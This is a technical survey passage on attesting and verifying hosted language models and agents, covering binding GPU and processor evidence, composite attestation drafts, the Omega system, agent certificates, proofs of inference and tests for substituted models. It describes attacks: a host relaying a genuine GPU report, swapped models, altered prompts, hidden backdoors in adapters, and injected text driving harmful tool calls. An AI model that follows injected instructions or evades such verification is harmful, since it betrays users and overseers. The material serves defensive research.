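Protected machines run more slowly, mainly because they encrypt data passing between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) measured a modest slowdown on H100 GPUs, and the slowdown shrank as inputs and batches grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger slowdown on a single H100 in Google's cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200 and found both very small and very large slowdowns.

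| Source | Hardware | Task | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek | H100 | Answering with language models | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched serving software | Typically about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
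| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | A model with 229 billion weights, long answers | 1.5–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models because they divide the difference by the protected machine's throughput. The table divides by the ordinary machine's throughput, which is more usual for a loss. Users also waited 22% and 28% longer for an answer to begin. The larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests on the protected machine, compared with about 40 on the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity as a starting point.

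Asad and Grunseid traced most of the loss on a single GPU to the way software sends commands. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. One popular serving program sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation. This added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and throughput fell by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and replaying them as a bundle. In a synthetic test, bundling reduced the ratio of protected to ordinary step time from 2.41 to 1.04.

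Much of the loss that Wang and colleagues measured may therefore come from software settings, but they did not look for the cause, and their GPU was a generation older. Even with well-tuned software, the loss is larger for short answers when a model is spread across several GPUs. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a 14% loss for answers of 256 tokens, which fell to a few percent at 2,048. Protecting a very large model would probably reduce its performance more for a bank that wanted one-word fraud verdicts than for one that wanted written summaries.

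None of these figures includes the overhead of producing and checking the evidence. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that combines attestation of the processor and GPU with an encrypted channel to the user. When the prototype served the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, its own components added a single-digit percentage to the GPU's processing time per request. Chantasantitam and colleagues report less than 11% overhead for common operations in their system, which measures data and outputs as well as the model.

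Loading slows by a larger proportion. On a fast disk, Tinfoil's checks make the first read of a model take about 80% longer, but they don't slow down answers once the weights are in GPU memory. Transfer to the GPU is also slower. Asad and Grunseid report speeds of 3.5 to 10 GB a second in protected mode, against 51.6 GB a second in ordinary mode, so moving a 100 GB model would take roughly 10 to 29 seconds instead of two. The bank faces these delays each time E starts a new copy, which matters little for a machine that runs for weeks but is noticeable for a service that adds machines whenever demand rises.

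## Binding evidence from several components

The attestation exchange gives the bank signed evidence from a processor. But most of a language model's computation runs on a GPU, a separate device that has its own memory, firmware and signing key and produces its own report. The bank can verify that both reports are genuine and still not know whether that processor is using that GPU.

### A genuine report from the wrong GPU

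*EnclaveX* (2026) explains that a verifier can learn from an NVIDIA H100's report that NVIDIA made the GPU, that the GPU is running in confidential mode, and that it signed the verifier's nonce. Confidential mode keeps the cloud provider out of the GPU's protected memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of these GPUs, explains that the GPU derives its signing key from measurements of its firmware and a secret fused into the chip.

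None of this identifies the virtual machine that uses the GPU. Suppose E has two machines. Machine 1 runs the bank's approved virtual machine, but with an ordinary GPU whose memory E can read. Machine 2 has an idle GPU in confidential mode. The approved software is a general-purpose image that works with either kind of GPU.

1. The bank sends a nonce, 9, and asks E for both reports.
2. E passes the nonce to the virtual machine on machine 1, which returns a genuine processor report.
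3. E passes the same nonce to the GPU in machine 2, which returns a genuine GPU report.
4. The bank checks the signatures, the nonces and the measurements, and everything matches. It sends a customer's transactions to machine 1, where the ordinary GPU processes them and E reads them.

The shared nonce shows that both reports are recent, but E can forward a nonce to any number of machines. The news report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes an attack in which researchers borrowed a GPU report in this way and also forged the processor's evidence.

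The bank needs a binding, a cryptographic link showing that separate pieces of evidence concern parts of the same running system. The virtual machine can create one by collecting the GPU's report and including a digest of it in the processor's report. With the toy rule used earlier, H(x, y) = x² + 3y mod 101, and a GPU report whose digest is 26, the virtual machine has the processor sign H(9, 26) = 58. If E later gives the bank a different GPU's report, with digest 33, the bank computes H(9, 33) = 79 and rejects the report because 79 does not match the signed value of 58.

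The digest shows only that the measured software had this GPU report when it requested its own report. E controls the wiring, so it could forward the software's request for a GPU report to machine 2 and still send the data to the ordinary GPU. To prevent this, the software has to send the data through an encrypted channel that only the GPU named in the report can open. Bodea and colleagues use a standard device protocol, SPDM, for this. The virtual machine and the GPU authenticate each other with certificates and agree on session keys, and the GPU rejects requests from outside the channel.

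The binding therefore depends on what the measured software does. Asad and Grunseid say the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation succeeds, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the last step, setting the GPU to "ready", as the user's choice. The bank should approve only an image that requires the GPU check, because one that merely supports the check would allow the substitution.

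Even a complete binding does not establish where the hardware is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a remote verifier cannot tell whether somebody is relaying the attested execution from another machine. If E relayed the whole encrypted channel to the GPU in machine 2, the transactions would still be in protected memory, but that machine might be in a building or country the bank had not agreed to.

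### Who signs and who appraises

Under the IETF's attestation architecture, a device is composite if a verifier has to appraise all its parts to judge whether it is trustworthy. The architecture does not specify whether each part signs its own evidence or who evaluates that evidence. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, draft of March 2026) distinguishes seven classes of composite attester. In most of them, a lead attester reports to an outside verifier on behalf of the other parts.

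| Class | Who signs the evidence about a component | Who appraises it | What the lead attester sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lead attester | The outside verifier | Its own claims about every component |
| 1 | The component | The outside verifier | The component's evidence, unexamined |
| 2 | The component | A verifier inside the lead attester | The result |
| 3B | The component | A specialist verifier that the outside verifier consults | The component's evidence |
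| 3P | The component | A specialist verifier that the lead attester consults | The result |
| 4 | Two attesters that share the work of describing one target | The outside verifier | Evidence from both |
| 5 | Varies, because the system mixes other classes | Varies | Varies |

Class 0 works only if the lead attester can read a component's memory directly, as old PCs could with their plug-in cards. With modern connections, firmware inside the component controls access, and malicious firmware can return whatever contents the lead attester's check requires. A GPU therefore has to produce its own evidence. An adapter is a file, so the measured software can load it into its own memory and hash it. The bank's assistant therefore belongs in class 5, with the GPU signing its own evidence and the virtual machine reporting on the adapters and prompts.

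In class 4, a computer might have one attester built into the processor and another in a separate security chip. If the second attester passes on the first one's evidence, it must check the signature on that evidence. Otherwise, Richardson and colleagues warn, it can become a "signing fool" that signs whatever it receives.

Some classes use attestation results as evidence, which Richardson and colleagues call stacked attestation. In class 2, for example, the lead attester appraises the GPU and tells the outside verifier that it passed. The outside verifier must then decide whether to trust the lead attester's appraisal, and it may never see the GPU's measurements. Layered attestation instead produces a single set of evidence with claims about different layers of one attester, such as its firmware and kernel. The measured boot described earlier is layered because each stage measures the next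 and nobody appraises the measurements along the way.

The draft is inconsistent about class 3B. It lists the class among those that include results as evidence, but describes the lead attester as sending raw evidence and the outside verifier as fetching the results. The practical difference for the bank is that the outside verifier chooses the specialist verifier in 3B, while the lead attester chooses it in 3P. In 3P, the outside verifier therefore has to check that it trusts whoever issued the result.

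### Counts, arrangement and nonces

Richardson and colleagues show that appraising each component is not enough, using the example of a car whose wheels each attest to their own condition. Most cars should have four wheels, so a car with three is untrustworthy even if all three pass. A car with five may be acceptable if one is in the spare holder, and a flat spare is a concern but doesn't prevent driving. The verifier therefore needs the number and position of the wheels as well as their condition. Richardson and colleagues assign the arrangement to a separate verifier, "Verifier le grand", while another verifier appraises the individual components.

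For the bank's assistant, the signed description of roles, counts and connections is the reference value for this second check. Without it, a verifier could confirm that every agent present was genuine and still not notice that the second analyst was missing.

Several verifiers also mean several nonces. If Intel's verifier and NVIDIA's each choose a nonce, the processor and the GPU will return different values, neither chosen by the bank. Richardson and colleagues offer two solutions. The verifier that starts the process can choose one nonce for everyone, and should sign it so that nobody can change it on the way. Alternatively, each verifier can use its own nonce. The lead attester then holds a mixture of evidence and results and has to show separately that the results are fresh. Richardson and colleagues refer to a technique in the IETF's architecture for doing this. A single nonce is easier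 for the bank to check, because it can look for its own value in every report, but it requires all the verifiers to cooperate.

The draft does not solve the main problem, which is how to bind the pieces of evidence together. In the diagrams for classes 1 and 2, the box that should show the binding reads "Binding=?". Richardson and colleagues suggest that the binding could come from the lead attester's signature or from a list of which component connects to which. They have not settled whether the lead attester signs the whole collection or only its own part. Two types of connection are still marked "TBD", and the sections on security and privacy are placeholders. In August 2026 they replaced the draft with a short notice that the work had moved to the working group's wiki.

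Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026) propose in a newer draft, *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, that the lead attester sign one token containing its own measurements and a digest of each device's evidence. Each device's evidence is sent separately in its original form, so the device's own signature remains valid. The toy example uses the same method, and in both cases the bank also needs an authenticated channel to know which device received the data.

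### Combined attestation from Intel and NVIDIA

Intel's attestation service can check a processor and its GPUs in one request. Client software collects evidence from the virtual machine and, separately, from the driver of up to eight NVIDIA GPUs, then sends it all to Intel (Intel, 2026). Intel appraises the processor's evidence and forwards the rest to NVIDIA, which compares it with its own reference values and returns a signed result. Intel checks the certificate on that result and embeds the result in its own signed token. This is close to class 3B, because the verifier consults the specialist.

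Intel's and NVIDIA's services must be available at the same time. If NVIDIA's service is slow or down, Intel issues no token, and a nonce may expire during the wait. Intel can use a local GPU verifier instead, but that verifier still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status.

A token that contains both results does not necessarily bind them together. Intel describes the two sets of evidence as independent and says that the GPU's server may be local or remote. In Intel's sample token, the virtual machine supplied a nonce and a public key for the processor's report, but no digest of a GPU report. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys for an encrypted channel, but nothing in the sample shows that the GPU described in the token is the one at the other end of that channel. The bank therefore has to rely on what it knows about the measured software.

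The sample policies, which set the rules for accepting a token, also don't check whether any GPUs are missing. They require every GPU in the token to pass, so a token that lists only seven of the bank's eight GPUs can still meet this requirement. Since each entry includes the GPU's unique identifier, the bank could add a rule requiring eight entries with different identifiers.

Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are developing a result format that includes a claim about whether all the components are "provably bound to each other" (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*). The claim can be true, false or unknown. Customers are supposed to release secrets only if the verifier has established that every component is bound and trusted. However, the claim is optional, and the draft prescribes no method for establishing it,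 so two verifiers could report "true" on different grounds. A cautious bank would treat a missing or unknown value as false and ask what the verifier checks before reporting "true".

The format assumes that the hardware stays the same after deployment. The provider must block any attempt to add a GPU to a running machine, because the attestation result would not reflect the change. Kostal and colleagues also assume that GPUs don't share confidential data directly with one another, which rules out the usual way of running a model too large for one GPU. The hardware is less restrictive. Asad and Grunseid describe encrypted links between GPUs, and NVIDIA's documentation page *Attestation* covers both GPUs and the switches that connect them.

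### Omega: binding models, adapters and agents

Binding the GPU to the processor does not cover the adapters, the agents' code or the rules the agents follow. Bodea and colleagues built Omega to cover these too. It runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, using an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. Omega divides the virtual machine into three privilege levels. A small trusted monitor has the most privilege, followed by the platform software, which includes an orchestrator that starts agents and checks their messages. The agents and the service that runs the model have the least privilege, so they cannot alter the software that measures them.

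Omega's protocol works as follows:

1. At start-up, the processor measures the monitor. Omega then measures the firmware and the platform software, and the boot continues only if they match reference values stored in the monitor. The platform also attests the GPU and opens an encrypted channel to it.
2. The user sends a nonce. The platform creates a key pair for a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which two parties agree on a secret key over an open network. It puts the nonce, a digest of the GPU's report and a digest of its public key into the processor's report.
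3. The user checks both reports and the software measurements, then completes the key exchange. From then on, the user encrypts requests with the shared key and does not have to repeat this step.
4. When somebody first uses an application, Omega fetches the agents' code, the model, the adapters and the agents' policy. It measures each of them and keeps the measurements in protected memory.
5. After each request, Omega measures the input, the user's own policy and the result. It returns these measurements with the stored ones and a second nonce, which the user sent with the request.

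In the toy example, the nonce and the GPU report together gave 58. If the public key has digest 14, the processor signs H(58, 14) = 73. If E substitutes its own key, with digest 15, the bank computes 76 instead of 73 and rejects the key. The GPU's report dates from start-up and cannot contain the bank's nonce, so the bank relies on the platform software to ensure that the report is fresh.

Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation, because Omega measures only what is new. They averaged the times below over 100 runs.

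| What Omega attests | Time | When it is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds | A user's first contact |
| Model | 15.6 seconds | First use |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds | First use |
| Input and output | About 0.2 seconds | Every request |

Attesting everything for each of 100 requests would take about 43 minutes. Reusing the stored measurements cuts this to about 46 seconds, most of which passes before the first answer.

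The alternative is to give each agent its own confidential virtual machine. Such a machine took about 18 seconds to boot, while Omega started an agent in about a tenth of a second, 181 times as fast. The comparison favours Omega somewhat, because its agents start on a platform that is already running. AMD's processors also limit a server to about 500 confidential virtual machines, which matters less when many agents share a machine. With agents that only ran an idle loop, Omega used about a tenth as much memory as separate confidential machines. Real agents would need more memory, which would narrow the gap.

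Bodea and colleagues also simulated 10,000 agents on 64 servers, using records of real demand from Microsoft's Azure cloud. With separate confidential machines, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 38 seconds for an agent to start, and Omega cut this delay by a factor of about 20. The advantage was smaller in tests of agents using websites, where Omega took 5% to 20% less time per turn than separate confidential machines. Those figures exclude the time spent computing measurements. Omega was 36% slower than ordinary containers, which offer no protection from the cloud provider.

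The prototype lacked the privilege levels, and Bodea and colleagues tested it without the measured start-up. They estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to task time, so the speed figures are probably about right. The missing isolation matters more for security, because a stored measurement describes a component as it was when Omega loaded it, and reusing it is safe only if no agent can change the component or the record afterwards.

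They also used an automated prover to check the protocol against an attacker who controls the network. The prover showed that if the final report passes verification, a genuine Omega system computed the result with the requested configuration. The proof assumes that the processor's and GPU's attestation works and that the connection to the registry is secure. It covers the protocol but not the prototype's code.

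Omega's policies record some of the connections between parts. A policy might let the coordinator call only one data service and one analyst, and the orchestrator checks each message against it. In five types of attack, malicious text caused harmful tool calls in about 98% of trials without the policies and in none with them. For one type, the defence was to ask the user for confirmation. Bodea and colleagues wrote the policies for these attacks, so the result shows that enforcement works but doesn't show that a bank would think of the right rules. The agents also became less useful. The best of the three models made the correct tool call for 99% of ordinary requests, but for only 81% when the malicious text was present and the policy was active.

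If the engineer mistakenly swapped the two agents' adapters in the application's code, which selects an adapter for each agent, the code that Omega measures would change. If the engineer instead swapped the files in the registry and kept their names, the report would reveal the mistake only if it paired each adapter's digest with its name or role. Bodea and colleagues do not specify such a pairing.

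Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as its measurement implies, and do not defend against anyone who compromises it later. If C hid a backdoor in the analyst's adapter before the bank approved it, every measurement would still match. They list attestation as their defence against backdoors in models, but it works only against an attacker who swaps the approved model for another. They also exclude physical attacks, leaks through side channels such as timing, and denial of service. Excluding physical attacks leaves a large gap for the bank, because E owns the building and the machines.

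Omega can bind the coordinator to the analyst because one measured orchestrator runs both. D's tool server runs elsewhere, and so might an agent from another company, so the bank would need separate evidence from each and a way to link the evidence together. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of protected computing for agents, lists attestation across such chains of agents as an open problem.

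## Checking agents and hosted models run by others

So far the bank has chosen the software, even where E owns the machines. It can't do so when its assistant calls a service that another firm runs. Suppose the analyst agent sends questions to a company-research agent belonging to F, a credit agency, and that D now hosts the tool server itself. The bank can't inspect either machine, and F's agent may pass the work on to a closed model from yet another company.

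Authentication shows who answered. F's agent signs its reply, and the bank checks the signature against F's certificate. Authorisation determines what F's agent may do, such as reading a customer's company name but not changing the customer's record. Attestation shows which model, prompt and tools produced the answer. If F replaces its agent's model, the replies still carry a valid signature and F keeps the same permissions, so only attestation can reveal the change.

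Many organisations do not yet authenticate agents. According to figures in *AI Identity*, only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% use shared API keys, which are passwords for software. When agents share a key, the bank's log cannot show which one made a request.

### Signed agent descriptions and tool listings

Agents often reach outside services through one of two protocols. MCP (Model Context Protocol), from Anthropic, connects agents to tools, and A2A (Agent2Agent), from Google, connects agents to each other. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card, which is a short file with its name, address and skills. The publisher can sign this card. An MCP server sends a list of its tools, with a name, a description and a request format for each.

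A valid signature on F's card shows that somebody with F's key published the card and that nobody has altered it since. *AI Identity* finds that A2A's signatures protect only integrity, and that the protocol leaves decisions about identity and permissions to other standards. MCP leaves identity out of scope by design, though it now supports OAuth 2.1, a standard way to grant a program limited permissions. Nothing links the card to the program that writes the replies, and Grigor and colleagues make the more basic objection that schemes of this kind assume an honest host.

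The bank can save a digest of D's tool listing and stop if the listing changes. This catches a new tool, or a description rewritten to slip instructions to the model. It does not catch a tool whose code changes while its description stays the same, as could have happened with the Postmark server. When the bank ran the tool server on its own rented machines, it could hash the code. Now that D runs the server, the bank needs evidence from D's machine about the code running there. Without that evidence, it can only limit the damage by sending D less data.

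### Credentials tied to a set of tools

The agent certificate that Zhou proposed in March 2026 goes further than a signed card because it stops working when the agent's tools change. It contains the tool digest described earlier, the model's name and version, and limits on what the agent may pass on to others. When the agent requests access, a verifier checks the certificate chain and compares the agent's current tools with the digest. An agent may issue a certificate to a helper agent only with the same or tighter limits, and each certificate must allow fewer further steps down the chain than the one before it.

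On a laptop, hashing a list of 100 tools took about 52 microseconds, and all the checks together added about 0.6 milliseconds to a tool call that normally takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. F may not want to show the bank its full list of tools, so Zhou offers a second version that uses BBS+ signatures. These let F prove selected facts about a certificate, such as that the model is on an approved list, without revealing the rest. Checking such a proof takes about 14 milliseconds instead of 0.1.

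The verifier receives the current list of tools as an input, so the result depends on who supplies it. Inside the bank, a gateway that handles every tool call can supply the list. When F's agent calls the bank, the list comes from F, and a dishonest F can send the certified list while running something else. The digest can also miss changes inside closed-source tools. The certificate therefore works well for catching unapproved changes within one organisation, or at a partner whose machines report accurately. Zhou treats showing that the declared model ran as a separate requirement, to be met with protected hardware, re-execution or a cryptographic proof.

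### Agent Trust Infrastructure

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested how much each kind of check contributes to stopping attacks. They simulated eight organisations, each with its own certificate authority and a team of five agents, and ran 14 types of attack with five language models. They added the checks in stages and counted how often the attacks failed.

| Attack | No checks | With identity and certificate checks | With attestation added |
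|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Different model behind the same agent | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 27% | 100% |
| Instructions hidden in data | 51% | 52% | 52% |

The swapped model shows why authentication is not enough. Its key and certificate were valid, it did the job it was given, and the attestation check was the first to stop it. Across all 14 attacks, adding rules on individual tool calls raised the share stopped from 43% to 84%. Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the figures for the certificate and prompt attacks from how the checks work, rather than measuring them.

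The experiment tested less than the word "attestation" implies. The whole simulation ran in one process, where the check compared the running model, the tool's module and function name, and a digest of the prompt with their approved values. It used no attestation hardware or signed reports. Such a check will always catch a swapped model if the host truthfully reports which model is running, so the 100% detection rate is little evidence that it would catch a host that lies. It would presumably also have passed a tool whose code had changed under the same module and function name.

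According to Nguyen and Husain, a new feature of their design is that the receiving organisation can check what the caller is running. In the simulated exchange, however, the check covered the agent that received the request. Their released software, which did not produce the experimental results, does have the caller send a signed report, but the caller's own host writes it. The bank would therefore learn of an unauthorised change at F if F's host is honest, but not if F itself is cheating.

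### Draft standards for agents

The IETF has no finished standard for attesting agents. Most of the proposals so far are individual drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months unless renewed. AIMS, a draft addressed to the IETF's working group on workload identity, combines existing standards into an architecture for issuing, using and retiring agents' credentials. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found that the security sections of AIMS were still marked as to do. Two drafts described earlier are also relevant to agents. Sharif's covers records of a model's lifecycle, and the one by Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad covers evidence from the devices in one machine.

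These drafts cover different things, and combining them would still leave the bank with a gap. A workload credential identifies a running process, and *AI Identity* describes it as authenticating "the container and not the content". Sharif's records contain what F chose to sign about its model. With both, the bank would know which process had answered and what F had recorded, but not whether that process ran the recorded model. The device draft could partly link the process to the recorded model if F's measured software also hashed its prompt, tools and model. Unfinished security sections are also common, and the taxonomy of composite attesters has one.

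### Ways to check a hosted model

If F names the model behind its agent, the bank has several ways to test that claim.

| Method | What the bank must hold | Cost | Where false alarms come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware evidence | Reference values and the chip maker's certificate | 1% to 39% of throughput in the tests described earlier | Honest software updates that change the measurements |
| Proof of inference | A commitment to the weights, plus the request, reply and proof | Roughly 40 to 95 times the original computation | A provider that serves a slightly different version from the one it can prove |
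| Re-execution | The weights, the full prompt and the random seed | About one more run for each reply checked | Rounding differences between machines |
| Substitution test | Access to the genuine model, or a record of its answers | Often a few hundred requests | Honest differences in how providers run a model |

Hardware evidence adds the least overhead to each reply, but F has to offer it. Grigor and colleagues point out that the operator of a large model service would have to modify its serving system to produce it. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that the method excludes providers that run on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. For a closed model, such as Tinfoil's private ones, the evidence can show only that the weights have not changed.

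### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference lets the bank check a reply by arithmetic, without the weights or special hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a digest that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each reply, it sends a proof that a model with those weights produced that output from the given input.

A language model mostly computes long sums of weights times inputs. For example, with weights 2 and 5 and inputs 3 and 4, the sum is 2×3 + 5×4, which the provider says is 26. The bank can check this with the sumcheck protocol, a method from the 1990s.

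1. Both sides draw a line through the weights, w(t) = 2 + 3t, which gives 2 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 1. The line through the inputs is x(t) = 3 + t.
2. The provider multiplies the lines and sends p(t) = 6 + 11t + 3t².
3. The bank checks that p(0) + p(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
4. The bank picks a random t, say 10. It computes p(10) = 416 and checks that w(10) × x(10) = 32 × 13 = 416.

The bank knows the inputs, and the provider uses the commitment to prove that w(10) is 32, so the bank never sees 2 or 5. If the provider claims 27 instead, it has to send a polynomial that adds up to 27, such as 6 + 12t + 3t². This gives 426 at t = 10, so the check fails. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than two values of t, and real systems choose t from an enormous range. A sum of 32,768 products needs only 15 rounds of this exchange. In practice, the provider derives each random value by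 hashing what it has already sent, so the bank does not have to take part and anyone can check the proof later.

This works for exact arithmetic, but models normally use rounded numbers, and their sums depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Provers therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and look up the other functions in tables. The system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) computes modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, so a false total that differs from the true one by exactly that prime would look correct. To prevent this, the system bounds every quantity so that no total can reach the prime.

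zkLLM, a system from 2024, produced such proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a time of 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights. Grigor and colleagues nevertheless wrote in December 2025 that such proofs scaled only to small and medium models, about the size of GPT-2, and needed 100 to 10,000 times the resources of the computation itself. In March 2026 Zhou gave a figure of about 120 seconds per interaction for a model with 7 billion weights, but took it from another system, BAID, and did not measure it. Nguyen and Husain describe BAID's proofs as covering the agent's program, so it is unclear whether the 120 seconds includes a proof of the model's computation.

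The newest results are from autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

| System | Model | Proving time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 104 seconds for 16 tokens, on 32 processor threads | One pass through the model |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, on one H100 | By default, one token |
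| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one workstation GPU | Every token of the reply |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds, on one workstation GPU | Random spot checks |

The DeepProve figure, from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), shows that proving is still slow on ordinary processors. FlashProve can handle a model with 400 billion weights partly because each token uses only about 17 billion of them. It proves requests in batches of 24, so a single client would wait nearly four minutes for a proof, although the average per request is nine seconds. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that a proof is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check, and that proving uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as serving the model.

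According to Solberg, FlashProve by default proves only that one token is the model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser rule. A bank that wanted evidence about a whole fraud report would have to turn on this setting. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply.

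*Sable* covers the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices, which follow from a seed that the bank helps to set. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Each proof is about 141 MB, so 10,000 requests a day would produce 1.4 terabytes of proofs daily. The proofs also leak a little information about the weights, enough to expose a closed model after some 20,000 proofs. For now, *Sable* suits open models such as the one B quantized. F's supplier would need something like FlashProve, whose proofs keep the weights secret.

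An exact proof raises no false alarms over rounding, but only if the provider serves the whole-number version of the model, which behaves slightly differently from the original. The one in *Sable* picks the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions, though its scores on two standard tests are within two points of the original's. Song objects that providers will keep serving the original, so an honest provider will sometimes be unable to prove its reply. He proposes leaving the serving software unchanged and proving that randomly chosen pieces of the real computation are correct to within their allowed rounding error. In his tests, none of the nearly four million honestly computed pieces was wrongly rejected.

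The price is a weaker guarantee. If a fraction σ of the work is bad and the verifier checks k random pieces, the chance of catching it is

P = 1 − (1 − σ)^k

Song sets σ at one half, so a provider can skip just under half of the work in every reply and still pass. He argues that common ways of cheating, such as using a smaller model, spoil nearly all of the pieces. If half the pieces were spoiled, checking seven would give a 99% chance of detection, but he checks 105 of each type because a provider working offline can retry until the random selection misses the spoiled ones. Lowering σ to 10% requires checking 691 of each type, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. His full test used a model with 0.6 billion weights, so the method is much less developed than the other two.

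### Running the model again

If the bank has the weights, it can repeat the computation itself. This works for the model that E runs, because B's files are public, but not for a closed model behind F's agent, because the bank has neither the weights nor the hidden prompts. An advantage of re-execution over sending test questions is that the bank can choose at random from last week's ordinary traffic, so the provider cannot know in advance which replies to get right.

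Some services check whether the two outputs are identical. *EigenAI* (2026) explains that a single differing bit would make an honest provider appear to be cheating. The provider therefore has to control its hardware and software tightly. *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that without this control there is no single correct output, and the auditor has to measure how far a reply deviates from an ideal run.

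*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) narrows the range of honest outputs by having the provider and the verifier use the same random seed. Suppose the model gives "suspicious" a probability of 60% and "normal" 40%. The seed produces a number between 0 and 1, and the model writes "suspicious" if the number is below 0.60. Rounding on another machine might move the boundary to 0.601, which changes the word once in a thousand times. A quantized copy might move it to 0.55, which changes the word once in twenty. If every token were like this one, 300 tokens would contain about 0.3 differences from rounding and 15 from quantization. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

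The reliability of these checks depends heavily on how answers are compared. Zhou asked nine hosted models the same questions repeatedly, with randomness turned off, and counted how many characters matched position by position. Repeated answers from the same model scored from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 down to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, because one early change shifts everything after it. Answers from different models scored 0.114 on average. At Zhou's best threshold for this measure, the rates of missed substitutions and false alarms add up to about 43%, which is far too high for a decision based on one answer, although Zhou concludes that simple text comparison is a practical way to verify a model's identity.

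He also derives a limit on what a dishonest provider can get away with. If a hosted model passes n randomly chosen prompts, the bank can be 99% confident that it fails on at most

ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

of all prompts. For 50 prompts this is 8.8%, and for 200 it is 2.3%. The formula is sound, but a bank with 10,000 requests a day would still have to allow for 230 wrong ones. A backdoor that needs a rare trigger fits easily within the limit. An honest model that fails some comparisons through noise would also rarely pass 50 in a row, so the limit is useful only with a method as precise as that of Karvonen and colleagues.

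### Tests for a substituted model

When the provider offers no help, the bank can send questions and compare the answers with those of the genuine model. The main difficulty is that honest providers' answers differ too, as Zhang and colleagues found, so a test that looks for any difference would accuse nearly all of them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether the answers are consistent with any of the legitimate ways to serve the model. The test met its target for false alarms on all 26 ordinary honest services it was tried on. When a service sent 10% of requests to another model, the test detected this after a few hundred requests, which cost a few cents and took a few minutes of GPU time.

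Substitution is harder to detect when it affects fewer requests. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to 1/ε in favourable cases and 1/ε² in others, where ε is the share of requests that go to the wrong model. The favourable case is presumably one where the substitute gives answers that the genuine model almost never gives. If the share falls from 10% to 1%, the bank needs ten times as many questions in the favourable case and a hundred times as many otherwise.

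The comparison also needs a trustworthy reference record. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that records each model's pattern of answers through a reseller, with the provider fixed and automatic switching turned off. If that provider was already serving a substitute, the record describes the substitute, and the genuine model will later fail the test. A provider that recognises the test questions can also send only those to the genuine model. These tests are a cheap way to find careless or greedy resellers, but passing one is weak evidence that a provider with a reason to hide a substitution is serving the genuine model.

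### Chains of agents and services

Zhou shows that a single unverifiable agent breaks the chain of verification for everything after it. If the agent at F is unchecked, its answer might have come from the wrong model, even if the bank can prove that its analyst agent processed that answer correctly. To settle disputes, he proposes that the sender and the receiver both sign a digest of each message, so that F cannot later claim to have received a different question.

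Grigor and colleagues allow each part of an agent to have its own type of proof. They show that the combination is sound if each proof is sound and each step's output matches the next step's input. However, the combination requires trust in every mechanism used. If the analyst relies on Intel's hardware and F's agent relies on another mechanism, an attacker who can break either one can forge the result.

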